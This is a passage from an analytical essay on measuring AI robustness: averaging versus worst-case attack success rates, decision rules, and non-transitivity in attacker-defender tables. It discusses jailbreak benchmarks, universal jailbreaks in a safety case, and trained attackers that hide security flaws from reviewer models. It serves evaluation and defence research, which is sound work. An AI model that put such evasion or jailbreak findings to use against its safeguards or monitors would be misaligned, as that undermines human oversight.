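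It is harder to be cautious about some assumptions than others. The model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts per year. But an assistant with a reputation for being useful might attract more attackers, and a jailbreak that one of them publishes would help the rest. The developer can allow for this only by guessing a higher n. Too much caution is also a problem, because an estimate inflated at every step no longer predicts harm, and Clymer and colleagues worry about false alarms that needlessly burden developers.

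The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards, or restrict access, within a month of a warning that risk will pass the threshold. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, risk took three months to pass the threshold. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't raise the number of attempts and that the harm takes a long time to bring about. If a novice could do the damage within days, a month would be too slow.

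The safety case is an argument that the assistant's expected additional harm stays below a threshold. One successful jailbreak wouldn't refute that, though it would refute a claim that the assistant can't be broken. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and the case as a whole is a template that doesn't establish whether any actual assistant is safe.

### Where the weights come from

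Records of past incidents are the most obvious evidence of which attackers to expect. To describe the period before attackers made much use of AI, Murray and colleagues drew on records from security agencies, police, vendors and the specialist press, mostly covering two or three years. Such records omit attacks that nobody noticed, and they describe attackers who faced older defences.

Competitions provide detailed data on attempts, but a few skilled entrants can dominate the results, as in the prompt-injection competition. An organiser can reweight the results, but still needs an estimate from outside the competition of how common people that skilled are among real attackers.

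Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one of their nine scenarios, let them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities of success. Language models playing the part of experts often gave lower estimates for the quantities. A tester needs these quantities to set the weights, but they are the least certain part of the calculation and cannot be measured by attacking the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes how to use simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the final result. Even so, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

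A tester can also assume weights for the average and publish them. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues) defines a distribution of conversations and estimates the probability of harm at three levels of attacker ability, from sending isolated prompts to steering the conversation adaptively. Readers who think real attackers are more or less able than this can at least see which assumption to change.

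Most published averages have no such basis. They give every attacker in a benchmark the same weight, so the real weights depend on which attackers the designers happened to include. With equal weights, D1, D2 and D3 in the invented table score 35, 45 and 45, and D1 is the best. Now suppose the designers add a slightly reworded version of a2 that succeeds exactly as often. The benchmark then has three columns:

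| Model | a1 | a2 | copy of a2 | Average of a1 and a2 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 35 | 43.3 |
| D2 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 36.7 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

D2 is now the best, although no model has changed and nobody has found a new way to attack one. Adding the copy cut a1's weight from a half to a third, and D1 beats D2 only when a1's weight is above 40%. The worst-case scores stay at 60, 70 and 45, because adding a copy can't raise the maximum.

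Rankings based on measured success rates can reverse in the same way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, eight attackers succeeded on average 14.8% of the time against Llama 2 and 17.8% against Qwen3, according to a trained classifier. One of the eight, PAIR, did better against Llama 2 (60%) than against Qwen3 (34%). Listing PAIR twice would change the averages to 19.8% and 19.6%, and listing it three times would change them to 23.8% and 21.0%. The reversal comes entirely from repeating PAIR in the list, though neither ranking is secure, because there were only 50 requests per model and the differences are small.

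PAIR has three standard versions, and a benchmark designer could reasonably list each one separately. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of another attack family on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The average success rate was 15.9%, but six closely related variants averaged 65.7% and the other 30 averaged 6.0%. A benchmark could therefore report almost any figure between 6% and 66% for the same attack family and model, depending on how many variants of each kind it included. Maple and colleagues ask testers to publish the rate for every variant and state the weights used in any average.

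Grouping the variants by family and giving each family one weight would help with obvious copies. But someone would still have to decide which variants belong to the same family, and equal weights for families are no more realistic than equal weights for variants.

### Which success rates can go into an average

An average isn't meaningful if its entries measure different things, even if the weights are good. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. The tester has to define that probability by saying what counts as a failure, which requests attackers are likely to make, and under what conditions they make them. Two success rates support a conclusion about safety if the underlying probabilities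 are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately.

Their main example compares two attack methods tested on Llama 2 13B. The published success rates were 89% and 31%, but the designers of the method with the higher rate had drawn 392 responses per request with their own method and only one with the other. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The number of tries alone could therefore explain the gap, which the designers had taken as evidence that their method was more effective.

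Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition succeeds without any jailbreak. They put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study, using a slightly different judge, had reported success rates of 31% for the same requests with one response each and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage may come from the number of tries.

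Errors by the judge can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Suppose two models each fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. On the first model's replies, the judge catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 30% of safe replies, so it reports a failure rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. On the second model's replies, it catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies, so it reports 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues give this pair of results and recommend checking the judge separately on each model.

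Choosing which requests to test also weights the average. Of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in one benchmark, only one was judged a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, while seven were judged borderline and two harmless. A model that answered the two harmless requests, as it should, would have scored worse for it.

### When attackers move to what works

The strongest objection to the expected score is that its weights depend on the defence, because attackers adapt to it. If a1 makes 90% of attacks, D1 has an expected score of 15. But if every attacker switches to a2 once D1 is deployed, D1 fails 60% of the time, even though the forecast was accurate before deployment.

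Risk analysts have had this debate about terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, its probability of success and its consequences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such estimates can misdirect spending on defence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further, arguing that the method is unjustified in general for opponents who gather information before they choose. An attacker who reads the defender's ranking of attacks can make it wrong by avoiding those at the top, or right by picking the top one, whatever the ranking was based on.

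Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In an invented example from Brown and Cox, a defender has records of two kinds of attack, A and B, but doesn't know that some attackers are elite and others ordinary:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

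The defender sees only the combined data in the bottom row and strengthens the defence against A. B works about twice as well as A for both groups. It looks weak in the combined data only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. If everyone switches to B and keeps their group's success rate with it, the overall rate rises from 29% to 49%. The 91% success rate comes from only 11 attempts, but the example shows that a column of a loss table may reflect who used a method as much as how well it works.

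One remedy is to let the weights vary with the defence. Write p(a|m) for the share of attacks that come from a when the defender uses m, so that the expected score becomes

E(m) = sum over a of p(a|m) × L(m,a).

The worst-case score W(m) is the special case of E(m) in which every attacker finds and uses the best method against m, so all the weight falls on the largest entry.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) estimates such probabilities by modelling the attacker's decision. The defender doesn't know the attacker's goals or beliefs, so the method represents them by probability distributions and simulates the decision many times. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the same approach to an organisation worried about its own staff. The simulated attack probabilities were quite different from the defender's first intuition and changed which defence was best.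 The weights therefore matter, but the simulated ones may be no closer to the truth, since they still depended on the defender's guesses about the attacker.

### Where the average predicts harm

Some failures occur without an opponent choosing the input. For example, an honest user may paste in a document whose odd wording makes the model misbehave. Brown and Cox accept ordinary probability estimates for hazards that strike at random, such as earthquakes and tornadoes, and accidental failures are also random. If users paste in 10,000 oddly worded documents in a year and the model fails on 2% of them, the developer should expect 200 failures. The highest failure rate for any type of document would be a poor estimate of the overall rate needed to predict that number.

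Unskilled attackers can be almost as predictable. Someone who copies the first jailbreak they find and gives up when it fails is not playing a best response, so the weights for such attackers won't shift much just because the defender changes models. The weights can still be wrong, and a defender may want a score that allows for a range of them.

The average may remain useful even when attackers adapt, if they adapt slowly. Suppose a2's share of attacks on D1 is 10% in the first month and rises by ten points each month until it reaches 100%. D1 does better than D3 for the first six months, equally well in the seventh and worse after that. Over the whole year, D1 fails on 41.3% of attacks and D3 on 45%. (D2 would be worse than either, because attackers facing it would have no reason to leave a1.) A defender who replaces the model every year should therefore choose D1, despite its worst-case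 score of 60. If the attackers all switched within a month, D3 would be better.

Attackers change methods faster than they gain skill or patience, so weights for kinds of people stay accurate longer than weights for techniques, as long as the test lets each kind of person choose a method. Clymer and colleagues partly follow this approach, since their weights describe how long novices persist and their red-teamers can try whatever works. A leaked jailbreak would change the success rates in their model at once, but would take longer to change how many people are willing to spend months on an attack.

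## Is there a sound definition between the average and the worst case?

An average requires a forecast of the attackers, which is hard to justify, while the worst case requires none. Several criteria, most of them from statistics and finance, lie between the two. Some use a rough forecast without fully trusting it, and others compare each model with the best that a defender could have done.

### Averaging over the worst share

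Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share of cases. To apply it to a loss table, rank the attackers from most to least successful against model m, keep the top ones until their weights add up to a chosen share α, and average their success rates. In symbols,

C(m) = min over t of [t + (1/α) × sum over a of p(a) × max(L(m,a) − t, 0)].

The best t is the success rate at which the worst share begins. C equals the expected score when α is 100%, and the worst-case score when α is no larger than the weight of the model's worst attacker. Papers often label CVaR by the share it excludes, so CVaR at level 0.95 covers the worst 5%.

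The earlier forecast for the invented table was p = (0.2, 0.8). The worst half for D2 has a total probability of 0.5, with 0.2 from its worst attacker, a1, and the other 0.3 from a2. D2's average over that half is therefore (0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 20)/0.5 = 40.

| Worst share α | D1 | D2 | D3 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 30 | 45 | D2 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 45 | D2 |
| 40% | 60 | 45 | 45 | D2 and D3 tie |
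| 20% | 60 | 70 | 45 | D3 |

CVaR adds nothing to the average failure rate if each case is a single attempt on which the model either fails or doesn't. If a model fails on 10% of attempts, its failure rate is 20% on the worst half of them and 100% on the worst 5%. CVaR therefore ranks models in the same order as the average does, except that models tie when they reach 100%.

CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity. Suppose one model does one unit of harm in every reply and another does 100 units in one reply out of 100. Both average one unit per reply, but over the worst 1% of replies the first averages one unit and the second averages 100. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) objects for this reason to safety training that limits only expected harm, since very safe replies can offset rare, severe failures. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*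 (2025) describes training on CVaR instead, and this training did better than standard training from human feedback in tests on sentiment and toxic text. *SHARP* (2026), a test of social harms, compares models mainly by their average risk over the worst 5% of prompts.

The score is hard to measure accurately when it covers only a small share of replies. The worst 1% of 1,000 replies is ten replies, and one of them can change the score a lot.

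### Robustness to most alterations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed that an image classifier should withstand most small alterations of an image instead of all of them. Let δ be a random alteration from a chosen distribution. A model h passes on image x, whose correct label is y, if

P[h(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ.

With a tolerance ρ of 1%, the model passes on an image if it is right on at least 99% of the image's random alterations. The score is the share of images on which it passes.

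Robey and colleagues proposed their criterion because adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst alterations that a search can find, usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. They proved that, in a simplified classification problem, this loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the data gain more dimensions for any tolerance above zero, but doesn't shrink when the tolerance is exactly zero. Their criterion is hard to optimise directly, so they trained on CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound.

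On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their model classified 93.82% of unaltered images correctly and passed the 99% test on 88.55%, but its accuracy under attack was 0.71%. The best adversarially trained model in the comparison scored 84.83%, 82.90% and 50.02% on the same three measures. An attacker looks for the 1% of alterations that the test allows the model to get wrong, so a model can score high on the test with almost no resistance to attack.

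On the invented table, a tolerance can give a very different score from CVaR. With p = (0.2, 0.8) and a tolerance of 20%, the evaluator may ignore a1, so D2 scores 20. CVaR over the worst 20% counts only a1, so D2 scores 70. If the tolerance falls to 19%, the evaluator can no longer ignore a1, and D2's score under the tolerance rule also jumps to 70. I would therefore not use a tolerance on a table with only a few columns.

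Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 models. They found that adversarial training usually did better than methods designed for random alterations, even on random alterations. That finding depends on the denominator. Zhang and colleagues tested only images that the model classified correctly to begin with, and they corrected what they considered an inconsistency in the earlier code, which had counted all images. The third column below converts their CIFAR-10 results for one network back to all images, assuming that an image the model gets wrong unaltered also fails the test:

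| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Passes 99% test, of those correct | Passes 99% test, of all images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 |

Adversarial training ranks first by one count and last by the other, but neither count is wrong. A user who wants the right answer would include all images, while a researcher studying only the effect of noise has a reason to leave out images that the model misclassifies even without noise. The last column is the only one that is very informative about attackers.

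In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) give less weight to the most extreme examples during training and report consistent gains against random alterations. Robustness to such alterations seems a sensible goal when the concern is sensor noise or bad weather.

### The worst case over plausible weights

A defender may know roughly how common each attacker is. Let P be the set of weights that the defender considers plausible. Each model's guarantee is its highest expected score over that set:

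G(m) = max over p in P of [sum over a of p(a) × L(m,a)].

If w is the weight on a1, the expected scores of D1, D2 and D3 are 60 − 50w, 20 + 50w and 45. Each score is linear in w, so its highest value is at one end of the range.

| Range for w | D1 | D2 | D3 | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 45 | D3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 45 | D2 |
| 0 to 1 | 60 | 70 | 45 | D3 |

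D3 has the best guarantee whenever the range includes both 0.3 and 0.5. The guarantee is the expected score when the range is a single point, and the worst-case score when it is the full range.

The full-range version goes back to Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory in the 1940s. Wald treated a statistician as a player in a zero-sum game against nature and studied the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. Economists call this rule maximin because, when applied to gains instead of losses, it maximises the minimum gain.

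The narrower ranges have a foundation in axioms that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave in 1989. A person who satisfies the axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions, or priors, and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Under the axiom about hedging, someone who is indifferent between two options should like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. With w between 0.2 and 0.6, D1 and D2 both guarantee 50, but the coin toss between them still scores 40. The coin toss also beats D3 at every value of w, so D3 wins only if the defender has to commit to one model.

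CVaR is a special case of this criterion, because the average over the worst half equals the worst case over all weights that at most double each attacker's forecast share. With p = (0.2, 0.8), w can range from 0 to 0.4, and the guarantees are again 60, 40 and 45. An evaluator who can't justify using the worst half may find it easier to argue that the forecast could be off by a factor of two.

The set might also contain one forecast from each of several experts. The guarantee then depends on whichever expert is most pessimistic about the model, so adding one outlying forecast can change the ranking even if all the other experts agree.

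### Minimax regret

Suppose a new attacker a3 succeeds 95% of the time against all three models. Every worst-case score is now 95, and the criterion can't distinguish between the models, even though they differ as much as before. Leonard Savage raised a related objection to Wald's rule in 1951. He thought it far too pessimistic when applied to losses, and suggested applying it to regret instead.

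In symbols, the defender's regret, already familiar from the game behind the table, is

r(m,a) = L(m,a) − min over m′ of L(m′,a).

The minimax-regret choice is the model whose largest regret is smallest. The best model against a1 loses 10 and the best against a2 loses 20:

| Model | Regret against a1 | Regret against a2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| D2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
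| D3 | 35 | 25 | 35 |

D3 wins, and a3 wouldn't change that, because every model's regret against it is zero. (NE-regret is a different quantity, which measures how much a strategy loses against opponents who play an equilibrium.)

Regret also works with a range of weights, if we compare each model with the best one at each w. For w between 0.2 and 0.6, the largest regrets for D1, D2 and D3 are 20, 20 and 15, so D3 wins again. For w between 0.2 and 0.4, they are 20, 0 and 15, so D2 wins.

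If the defender can choose at random, minimax regret and maximin recommend different mixtures. Using D1 60% of the time and D2 40% gives a regret of 24 against both attackers, below D3's 35. This mixture's worst-case score is 44, compared with 40 for the coin toss.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) applies minimax regret to games in which players know which types of opponent are possible but have no probabilities for them. It proves that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, in which each player minimises their largest regret.

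The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the table. If we add a model D4 that a1 never beats and a2 beats 90% of the time, the best loss against a1 falls from 10 to 0. D3's largest regret then rises to 45, while D1's stays at 40. D1 becomes the choice, even though nobody would deploy D4 and neither D1 nor D3 has changed. Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. The dependence may be tolerable for a company choosing between the models it has, but on a public leaderboard it means a new entry can reorder the old ones.

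### MultiRobustBench and what followed

MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023) scores image classifiers with a relative measure similar to regret. Besides the expected and maximum errors, its framework includes a list of errors, one per attack, each with its own limit. A model passes only if it meets every limit. This avoids combining the errors into one number, but requires setting a limit for every attack.

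For the leaderboard they used a competitiveness ratio, which divides the model's accuracy against an attack by the best accuracy that any model can reach against it:

ratio(m,a) = 100 × accuracy(m,a) / best accuracy(a).

Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid the a3 problem, where one attack that defeats everyone dominates the score. Using 100 − L as the accuracy, the invented table gives these ratios:

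| Model | Ratio for a1 | Ratio for a2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| D2 | 33 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| D3 | 61 | 69 | 65 | 61 |

D1 does best on the average and D3 on the lowest ratio, so using the ratio still requires choosing between an average and a worst case.

The benchmark tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy against each of these 180 attacks, so Dai and colleagues estimated it by training small networks specifically against each one. The highest average ratio was 67.76. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30, from a model that ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio.

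They concluded that defences had made progress on average, but that every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Longer training could widen the gap between the average and the worst case. In one experiment, the average ratio generally rose over 200 passes through the data while the worst-case ratio fell, mainly because of elastic distortions, which shift pixels around. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but left the worst-case ratio about the same.

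In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues doubted that one fixed model could resist all current and future attacks, and argued for models that developers can repair quickly. (They also described the 3.30 as a robustness of 3.30%, although it is a ratio and not an accuracy.)

Later results don't show that anyone has closed the gap. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained classifiers against 21 types of attack and beat the average ratio of an earlier leaderboard model for one of four network designs. They give no worst-case ratio. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, each of three pixel-level attacks has a weight of 6 and each of the 18 others has a weight of 1, so each group counts for half. They also retrained with other weights for the pixel-level attacks. Raising that weight from 1 to 12 increased accuracy against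 the pixel-level attacks from 50.4% to 53.2% and reduced accuracy against the others from 53.0% to 49.2%. The overall average stayed between 51.8% and 52.6%, which hides most of the change.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports average and worst-case scores for ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Robustness averaged across several kinds of limit on pixel changes was 12.3 points lower than in a test with only one kind, and robustness under the worst kind was 23.5 points lower. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a family of image models called DINOv2 did well on both the average and the maximum, although against a different set of attacks.

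### What the evaluator still has to choose

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor compared decision rules by how they respond to changes in the table that arguably shouldn't matter. None of the rules met all of his conditions. An equal-weight average can rank the models differently when someone lists an attacker twice. Minimax regret can change its ranking when someone adds a bad model, as happened with D4. Maximin can change its ranking when one attacker gets stronger by the same amount against every model. If a1 gains 30 points against every model, the worst-case scores of D1, D2 and D3 become 60, 100 and 75, and D1 replaces D3 as the best, even though the differences between the models against each attacker haven't changed.

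An expected score passes all three tests, provided that a copied attacker shares the original's weight. But it passes only because the evaluator has already supplied the weights. The intermediate criteria ask for other inputs instead, in addition to the list of attackers that they all need:

| Criterion | What the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|
| Average over the worst share | The weights, the share α, and whether the cases are attackers, prompts or replies |
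| Robustness to most alterations | The distribution of alterations, the tolerance ρ, and which images count |
| Worst case over plausible weights | The set of weights |
| Minimax regret | The models that count as alternatives |
| Competitiveness ratio | The reference accuracy for each attack, and an average or a minimum |

An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can often choose the winner. It helps to fix the choices beforehand and to publish the points at which the winner changes. D2 has a better guarantee than D3 until the upper end of the range for w passes 0.5, after which D3's is better. A reader who is sure that a1 makes up less than half of all attacks can therefore choose D2 over D3 without an exact forecast.

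## Do attackers and defences really lack a single order of strength?

The choice of definition seldom matters if two models rarely swap ranks when the attacker changes. Most research on whether a single order of strength exists comes from games such as Go and chess, where players face each other directly. In such games there may be no single order at all, because results can be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

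### Why one rating per player can fail

Elo ratings, best known from chess, give each player a single number r. The predicted chance that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points means a 76% chance of winning. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the Elo formula predicts 50% for every match between them, although each result is certain.

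The same thing happens in computer Go. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, used results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and for another program, Zen. Three of the eight programs form a cycle. One is an AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another is a version with a policy network, which proposes moves. The third is Zen. The table gives the percentage of games won by the first program in each pair:

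| Match | Actual | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network v. policy network | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| Policy network v. Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen v. value network | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. No other ratings would give the right favourite in all three, because the value network would have to be rated above the policy network, the policy network above Zen, and Zen above the value network.

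Balduzzi and colleagues split a win table into a transitive part, which ratings can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. They work with the logarithm of the odds, but the arithmetic is simpler with percentage points above or below 50. A program's rating is then its average margin over the whole pool, counting zero against itself. The value network's margins are +20 and −10, so its rating is 10/3 = 3.3. The policy network's rating is (−20 + 50)/3 = 10, and Zen's is (10 − 50)/3 = −13.3. The transitive part of each match is the difference between the two ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder:

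| Match | Margin over 50 | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network v. policy network | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy network v. Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen v. value network | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The cyclic part is larger than the transitive part in every match. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a table of win probabilities only if its cyclic part, on the log-odds scale, is zero.

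Their extended version of Elo gives each player two more numbers, c and d, and adds c_i × d_j − d_i × c_j to the rating difference. It predicts the right favourite in all three matches, and its error across the eight programs is 0.35, compared with 0.85 for ordinary Elo. We should expect some improvement from two extra numbers per program.

Like equal-weight averages, these ratings can change order when someone adds copies. If someone entered the value network three times, its average margin would be +2 and the policy network's would be −2, so the two would change places. (Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging that ignores such copies.)

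### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles follow a common pattern in the games people enjoy, with little non-transitivity among the weakest and strongest strategies and a lot among those in between. If height represents the strength of strategies and width represents the amount of non-transitivity among strategies of about that strength, this pattern has the shape of a spinning top.

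Czarnecki and colleagues proved only that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Each of 2^n strategies can then open by signalling its identity number, read the opponent's number, and play on to a result fixed in advance for that pair. These results can follow any pattern, including a cycle through all 2^n strategies. In Go, n is at least 1,000, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Many of these strategies lose on purpose, so hardly anyone would use them. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

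They based the shape on measurements of nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 computer players by varying the depth and random seed of standard search algorithms, and added some players that try to lose. They sorted the players by Nash clustering, which finds the game's equilibrium, puts the players that the equilibrium uses in the first cluster, and repeats the process with the rest. If a game has a clear order of strength, each cluster contains one player. The three Go programs above would form a single cluster of three.

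The clusters were largest at intermediate strength in all nine games. But the players were a narrow sample, most of them variants of two algorithms, and the Go board was only 3×3. The pattern also fails in some games that theorists invented. In Blotto, where each side divides its troops among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as the players get stronger. Attacks on AI models may have more in common with Blotto than with chess, since a defender who concentrates on some kinds of attack can be left vulnerable to others.

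Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using a collection of over one billion online games. They found the most non-transitivity at ratings of 1300 to 1700, and less above and below, both when they measured it with Nash clusters and when they counted three-way cycles.

However, each "player" in their table is a rating band, which averages over many people and so hides differences in style. Where the sample had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which contains no cycles. The band with the most non-transitivity also has the most players. Part of the narrowing at the ends may therefore be due to missing games.

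### The superhuman program that lost to a novice

On the spinning-top hypothesis, cycles should matter little to the strongest players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report a striking exception. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that already plays much better than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacking program still won 36 games out of 50. Training it took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. (These results predate the effort by KataGo's developers to train it against the attack.)

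The attacking program is poor at Go. It wins by leading KataGo into blunders that a human would avoid. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and by 65.5 in another. In a month on a public online server, it played over 2,300 games and ended up with a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. It would therefore lose to most amateurs, though not to every beginner, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs.

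The test against humans had one flaw. The attacking program chooses its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, but it predicted KataGo's replies even when it was playing people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped the program much, because it also did badly against some earlier versions of KataGo.

A strong player can also use the attack. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the program's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

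None of the computer players that Czarnecki and colleagues generated was trained to beat one particular opponent, so their sample could easily have missed a case like this. Someone attacking an AI model is more like the program built to beat KataGo than like a random Go player. That program was also specialised to KataGo, and without further training it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

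### From cycles to interaction

A loss table can't contain a cycle of this kind, because models don't attack each other and neither do attackers. (The circle of best responses in the invented table describes how each side would switch, not who beats whom.) The matching question is how far a model's general weakness and an attacker's general strength explain the success rates, and how much depends on the particular pairing. Balduzzi and colleagues split tables of programs and tasks in this way, into skill, difficulty and a remainder. For a loss table, write

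L(m,a) = μ + w(m) + s(a) + i(m,a).

Here μ is the average of the whole table, and w(m) is how far model m's average lies above μ, so a higher w means a weaker model. Similarly, s(a) measures the strength of attacker a. The remainder, i(m,a), is the interaction.

In the invented table, μ is 41.7. The model averages are 35, 45 and 45, and both attackers average 41.7, so s is zero for each of them. Without any interaction, both attackers would succeed 35% of the time against D1 and 45% of the time against D2 and D3. The interactions are the differences from those figures:

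| Model | w | i with a1 | i with a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | −6.7 | −25 | +25 |
| D2 | +3.3 | +25 | −25 |
| D3 | +3.3 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring each term and summing the squares over the table shows how much of the variance that term explains. The models account for 5%, the attackers for none and the interaction for 95%, so the invented table is an extreme case.

Franco's table of three Claude models is very different and has no reversals. The models explain 53% of the variance, the attack methods 37% and the interaction 10%, so a table can have some interaction without any reversal. Two models change places only when the difference between their interactions outweighs the difference between their values of w.

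The apparent interaction between attackers and models also depends on the scale. Suppose a stronger attacker doubles the odds of success against every model. The success rate then rises from 1% to 2% against one model and from 50% to 67% against another. This looks like a large interaction on the percentage scale, but there is none on the log-odds scale, and the order of the models stays the same. Tables of percentages with many entries near 0% or 100% therefore tend to exaggerate the interaction.

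### What the measurements show

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained attackers to hide known types of security flaw in software changes, and reviewers to find them. They tested attackers from several stages of training against reviewers from several stages, with 120 attempts per pairing. The best and worst reviewers differed by 31 percentage points on average, and the best and worst attackers by 33, so general strength mattered a lot. The interaction, which is the part of each pairing's result that these averages don't explain, had six times the variance that sampling error would produce. At an evasion rate of 14%, which was typical when attacker and reviewer came from the same stage, sampling error is about 3 points, so six times the variance would correspond to an interaction of about 8 points.

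Pahwa and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because many of the rates are low, and low rates alone can create an apparent interaction. All the attackers also came from the same training process, in which later copies were generally better than earlier ones. Unrelated attackers might differ more in which reviewers they can fool.

They did not count how many pairs of reviewers switch order because, with this much noise, about 14 of the 15 pairs would appear to switch even if there were no real pattern.

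*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) seems at first to show almost no interaction between attacks and defences. The study put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. An automated search produced 100 prompts aimed at each safeguard and 100 aimed at the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried all 800 prompts against each safeguard and the unprotected model. Which defence was being scored explained 97.7% of the variance in success rates, while which search had produced the prompts explained 0.7%.

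Most of that result comes from one safeguard, a guard model, which is a separate language model that screens prompts and replies. It let through at most 3% of the prompts from any search, while success rates against the other safeguards ranged from 49% to 79%. Without the guard model, the two shares are 66.7% and 8.5%, which leaves about a quarter for interaction and noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this comparison only once, so they could not separate interaction from noise.

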